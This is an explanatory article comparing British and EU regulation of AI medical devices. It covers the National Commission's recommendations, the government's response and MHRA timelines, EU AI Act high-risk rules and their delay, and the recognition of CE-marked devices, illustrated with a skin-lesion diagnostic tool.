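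The Commission called for a way to authorise updates in advance, an idea already in the MHRA's 2024 plan. It argued that AI models need regular updates to stay safe and that current rules make this difficult. Advance approval suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee and control, so it works less well for a device built on another company's language model. That company may change or withdraw the model for reasons unrelated to healthcare.

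The Commission wanted monitoring to continue throughout a device's working life. Manufacturers would report more regularly on how their products perform, including any deterioration, and the public could look up safety information about a particular device. ABHI said that reports of individual incidents are not enough for software. A broken implant is an obvious failure, but software does harm indirectly, for example through misleading outputs or users who trust it too much. Often the only way to notice the harm is to measure performance over many cases.

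That is hard work, and hospitals would have to do much of it. To find out whether a skin cancer tool is becoming less accurate, someone has to compare its estimates with biopsy results that arrive weeks later, and follow up at least some of the patients it classified as healthy. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, welcomed the report but said that "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI at the scale needed. This is probably the most serious reservation about the package. New rules can oblige a manufacturer to analyse data about its product, but the data come from hospitals, and those without the staff to collect them can supply little.

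According to HTN, the Commission wants manufacturers and healthcare providers to share responsibility by stating in their contracts which risks each will control, so that frontline staff are not left with all the responsibility after a product arrives. It also called for a toolkit to help providers judge whether they are ready for AI, and a collection of good practice from those already using it.

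The Commission was more cautious on liability. It recommended that the Department of Health and Social Care bring health organisations together to make sure patients can get redress for substandard care. The recommendation leaves open who would pay, which had divided respondents.

The Commission also recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules. Fines would give the agency a milder penalty than forcing a device off the market or prosecuting its maker, which would be drastic if, for example, a company neglected its surveillance plan but sold a useful product.

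### What the government has agreed to, and when

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, less than four weeks after the Commission published them. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) gives initial steps for each. In Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), Denniston said he was "delighted".

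The main dates appear in Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), a summary by a patient safety charity:

| When | What the government or the MHRA has promised |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | Applications open for the third phase of the AI Airlock |
| By December 2026 | Draft MHRA guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
| By spring 2027 | A roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations |
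| During 2027 | An MHRA consultation on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them |

The draft guidance had not appeared by the first days of December 2026, though the MHRA still had most of the month to publish it.

The government is still some way from carrying out the recommendations it has accepted. On staged authorisation, for instance, it has promised only to explore new routes. The consultation on classification will come about three years after the MHRA wrote in its 2024 plan that many AI products would move up a class, and any new rules will come later still. The timetable has already slipped once. In October 2025, Digital Health's *Overarching AI regulation expected by mid 2026, says MHRA chief* (2025) reported that Tallon expected the Commission to set out a framework by the middle of 2026. The Commission instead produced a set of recommendations for a framework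 in September.

Until the rules change, companies can keep selling Class I AI products without outside assessment, and companies updating higher-class products must still work within the existing system.

The future role of the AI and Digital Regulations Service is also unclear. Denniston praised the HRA for helping to develop the service when the Commission began work, according to the HRA's *HRA supporting new National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. Neither the MHRA announcement of the recommendations nor Patient Safety Learning's summary of the government's response mentions the service, yet several of the recommendations are close to its existing work. The Commission wants educational material on the regulatory process, which the service already offers, and the readiness toolkit for providers, which partly overlaps with the service's guidance for adopters. It also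 wants predictable ways for innovators to talk to regulators early, which resembles the specialist support that the service's partners promised at its launch in 2023.

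## Medical AI under the EU AI Act and under British rules

The European Union has a general AI law, which Britain has so far avoided. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers AI in every sector. It bans a few uses and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which will include most AI for diagnosing disease. Those duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

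### How a medical AI product becomes high-risk

Article 6(1) of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

Annex I includes the EU's Medical Device Regulation and a related law on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue. AI software that counts as a medical device is therefore high-risk whenever its device class requires outside assessment by a notified body, the EU's counterpart to an approved body. Most Class I devices do not need this assessment.

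Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), leaves little diagnostic software in Class I. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software in all three of these higher classes needs assessment by a notified body.

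Device class therefore matters even more in the EU than in Great Britain. A company whose product stays in Class I avoids review by a notified body and usually the Act's high-risk rules. The main exceptions are sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Emergency patient triage, for example, is normally high-risk whatever the device class.

### What high-risk status adds to device law

To device law's general safety requirements, the AI Act adds others aimed at problems that are typical of AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour:

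- Risk management must cover threats to people's fundamental rights as well as their health and safety.
- Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom hospitals will use the system, and the manufacturer must check the data for bias.
- The system must automatically keep logs, so that investigators can trace what happened when something goes wrong.
- The design must allow a person to oversee the system, disregard its output and stop it.

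The Act also places duties on hospitals, which are "deployers" under its terms. A hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell staff before they start working with a high-risk system.

The EU AI Act gives patients limited rights. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, and so does the right to an explanation of the decision, so neither would normally help a patient whose melanoma a diagnostic tool had missed.

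Companies that break the high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may not face a fine.

### One assessment for both laws

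A manufacturer follows the usual procedure for its device, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate approval. The manufacturer can also build those requirements into the quality and risk management systems it already runs under device law.

This depends on notified bodies knowing enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets existing notified bodies for devices check AI requirements if authorities have already assessed their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for formal designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

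The amendments also let the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements for manufacturers where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify when those limits apply. This power does not cover hospitals' duties.

### The law in December 2026

The high-risk rules for medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the necessary authorities. The European Parliament and Council adopted the delay on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. The main dates for medical AI are now:

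| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| Since February 2025 | Companies and hospitals must take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI (a duty that the July 2026 amendments softened) |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product laws |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for medical devices that need a notified body |
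| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A manufacturer that starts selling a device before August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2030, which probably covers many tools sold to public hospitals. For other products, the exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then hold back improvements, even though AI models need regular updates.

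The legislators also argued over how the Act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws. Products under the laws listed in Section A of Annex I must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products in Section B, the EU writes similar requirements into the law for that type of product. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by a Portuguese innovation institute, reports that in March 2026 Parliament wanted to move the Section A laws to Section B. The final law moved only machinery, so medical devices remain in Section A.

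That could still change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would reform device law and move medical devices to Section B. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee voted for a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree a final law.

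Moving devices to Section B could remove the Act's duties on hospitals. When the EU moved machinery, it told the Commission to carry over the requirements on design, quality management and monitoring, but not the duties on users. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned on the day of the vote that AI Act exemptions and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies, which earn money from such checks. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, preferred more guidance to changes in the framework.

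The reform would also rewrite the device classification rules, and Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, describes the new rules as more relaxed for certain devices. Diagnostic software that dropped to Class I as a result would no longer need a notified body, so it would usually stop being high-risk.

### The skin-lesion tool in the EU and Great Britain

If the company with the mole-analysing software also wants to sell it in the EU, Rule 11 puts the tool in Class IIa at least, because it gives doctors information for a diagnosis. A missed melanoma can kill, which points towards Class III, though the company might argue for a lower class if a dermatologist examines every patient. A notified body must assess the tool in any of these classes, so it will be high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028.

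| | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Device class | Class IIa, IIb or III | Probably Class IIa |
| Outside check | A notified body, which will also check AI Act requirements from August 2028 | An approved body, under device law only, unless the tool has a CE mark |
| Duties on the hospital | AI Act duties on oversight, monitoring and logs from August 2028 | The NHS clinical safety standard DCB0160, with possible CQC inspection (both in England) |
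| Changes after sale | Device law may require a new review; from August 2028 the AI Act will allow some changes planned at the first assessment | A significant change may require a new assessment; the MHRA has promised draft guidance |
| Penalties | National penalties under device law, plus AI Act fines from August 2028 | Withdrawal from sale or prosecution; ministers have accepted a recommendation to add fines |

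Until August 2028, the main difference between the EU and British rules for this company is the device's class. A higher class brings closer scrutiny of the device's clinical evidence, which costs money but could expose a weak product.

After that date, the EU will have stricter rules on how the company builds the tool. British rules will still be stricter on English hospitals in one respect, because DCB0160 requires a hospital to make its own risk assessment, whereas the AI Act mostly requires hospitals to follow instructions and watch for problems.

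The AI Act lets the manufacturer of a system that keeps learning after sale describe future changes at the first assessment and make them later without a new assessment under the Act. The manufacturer must still follow medical device law, which has separate rules on significant changes.

### The case for each approach

The best argument for the EU's approach is that binding duties address problems that voluntary principles may not. If the skin tool's training photographs show mostly pale skin, the AI Act will require the company to find and address the gap, and a notified body will check its work. The MHRA still relies largely on recommendations to deal with such gaps.

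The Act also helps manufacturers that build on another company's model by requiring the supplier to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the manufacturer needs to comply. Britain has no equivalent rule for medical AI, and a small company may struggle to get such terms from a large AI developer on its own.

Critics say the EU has put a second set of rules on top of a demanding device law. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a conference in Barcelona called for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products. EU legislators accepted that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". They have already postponed the rules for devices once, and manufacturers do not know whether those rules will apply in their present form.

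The best argument for Britain's approach is that a specialist regulator can fit the rules to the product and adjust them quickly. The MHRA issued its 2026 guidance on AI note-taking tools without having to wait for Parliament, and a single law covering every sector could hardly deal with one type of product in such detail.

But Britain is quick mainly at issuing guidance. The MHRA has yet to consult on the changes to device classes it planned in 2024, while the EU proposed and passed its delay to the high-risk rules in about eight months. Delaying a law is easier than designing one, but it is still hard to argue that Britain changes binding rules faster.

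On balance, the EU has better rules than Britain on training data and on access to information from model suppliers, but no medical device has to meet those requirements yet.

### Northern Ireland's position

Both systems already apply within the United Kingdom, because Northern Ireland follows EU device law under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on the region. A hospital in Belfast can buy the skin tool if it has a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. The British equivalent, the UKCA mark, is not enough on its own.

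The AI Act does not automatically apply in Northern Ireland, because the UK and the EU must agree before a new EU law of this kind extends there. But changes to EU device law normally do apply there. If the EU moves medical devices to Section B and writes AI requirements into device law, those requirements could apply in Northern Ireland without a separate agreement on the AI Act.

### Great Britain's acceptance of CE-marked devices

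Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, under arrangements that were due to end by June 2030. *Medical devices regulations* (2026), an MHRA consultation that opened in February, proposed to indefinitely accept those that meet current EU rules.

The government decided in favour of indefinite recognition for eligible CE-marked medical devices on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that 608 of the 1,056 respondents supported recognition for all the devices covered, 335 opposed it, and 102 wanted a narrower version. Seven of the nine patient groups that responded were opposed. Respondents' concerns included safety oversight and accountability if Britain did not carry out its own review.

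The practical case for recognition is strong because more than 90% of devices registered for use in Great Britain have a CE mark, and some manufacturers might have left the market rather than pay for a second approval. Elaine Gemmell, head of regulatory affairs at the innovation organisation InnoScot Health, called the decision "hugely significant" in the organisation's *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*. Parliament still has to approve the change, which the MHRA wants in place before 30 June 2028.

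The decision to recognise CE marks will limit what Britain can achieve by changing its own device classes. If the MHRA moves a type of AI software from Class I to Class IIa, a company using the UKCA route will need an approved body, but a competitor with a CE mark will not, even if the EU has put the same software in a lower class. The 102 respondents who wanted a narrower version would have limited recognition to devices whose British class is the same as or lower than their EU class, but the government appears to have chosen the broader option. This could matter if Britain tightens its classification of software while the EU relaxes Rule 11.

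The British route will remain open, and in July 2025 the MHRA said it should concentrate on innovative products new to the market, including AI as a medical device. But a company that wants to sell in both markets has good reason to get a CE mark first and use it in Great Britain too. British patients may then benefit from the AI Act's requirements on training data, although its duties on hospitals will not apply to NHS hospitals in Great Britain.

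The MHRA will keep some control over CE-marked products. Manufacturers must register them and follow British post-market surveillance rules, and those based abroad must appoint a UK representative. For CE-marked AI tools, monitoring after sale will be the MHRA's main chance to find problems that a notified body missed.
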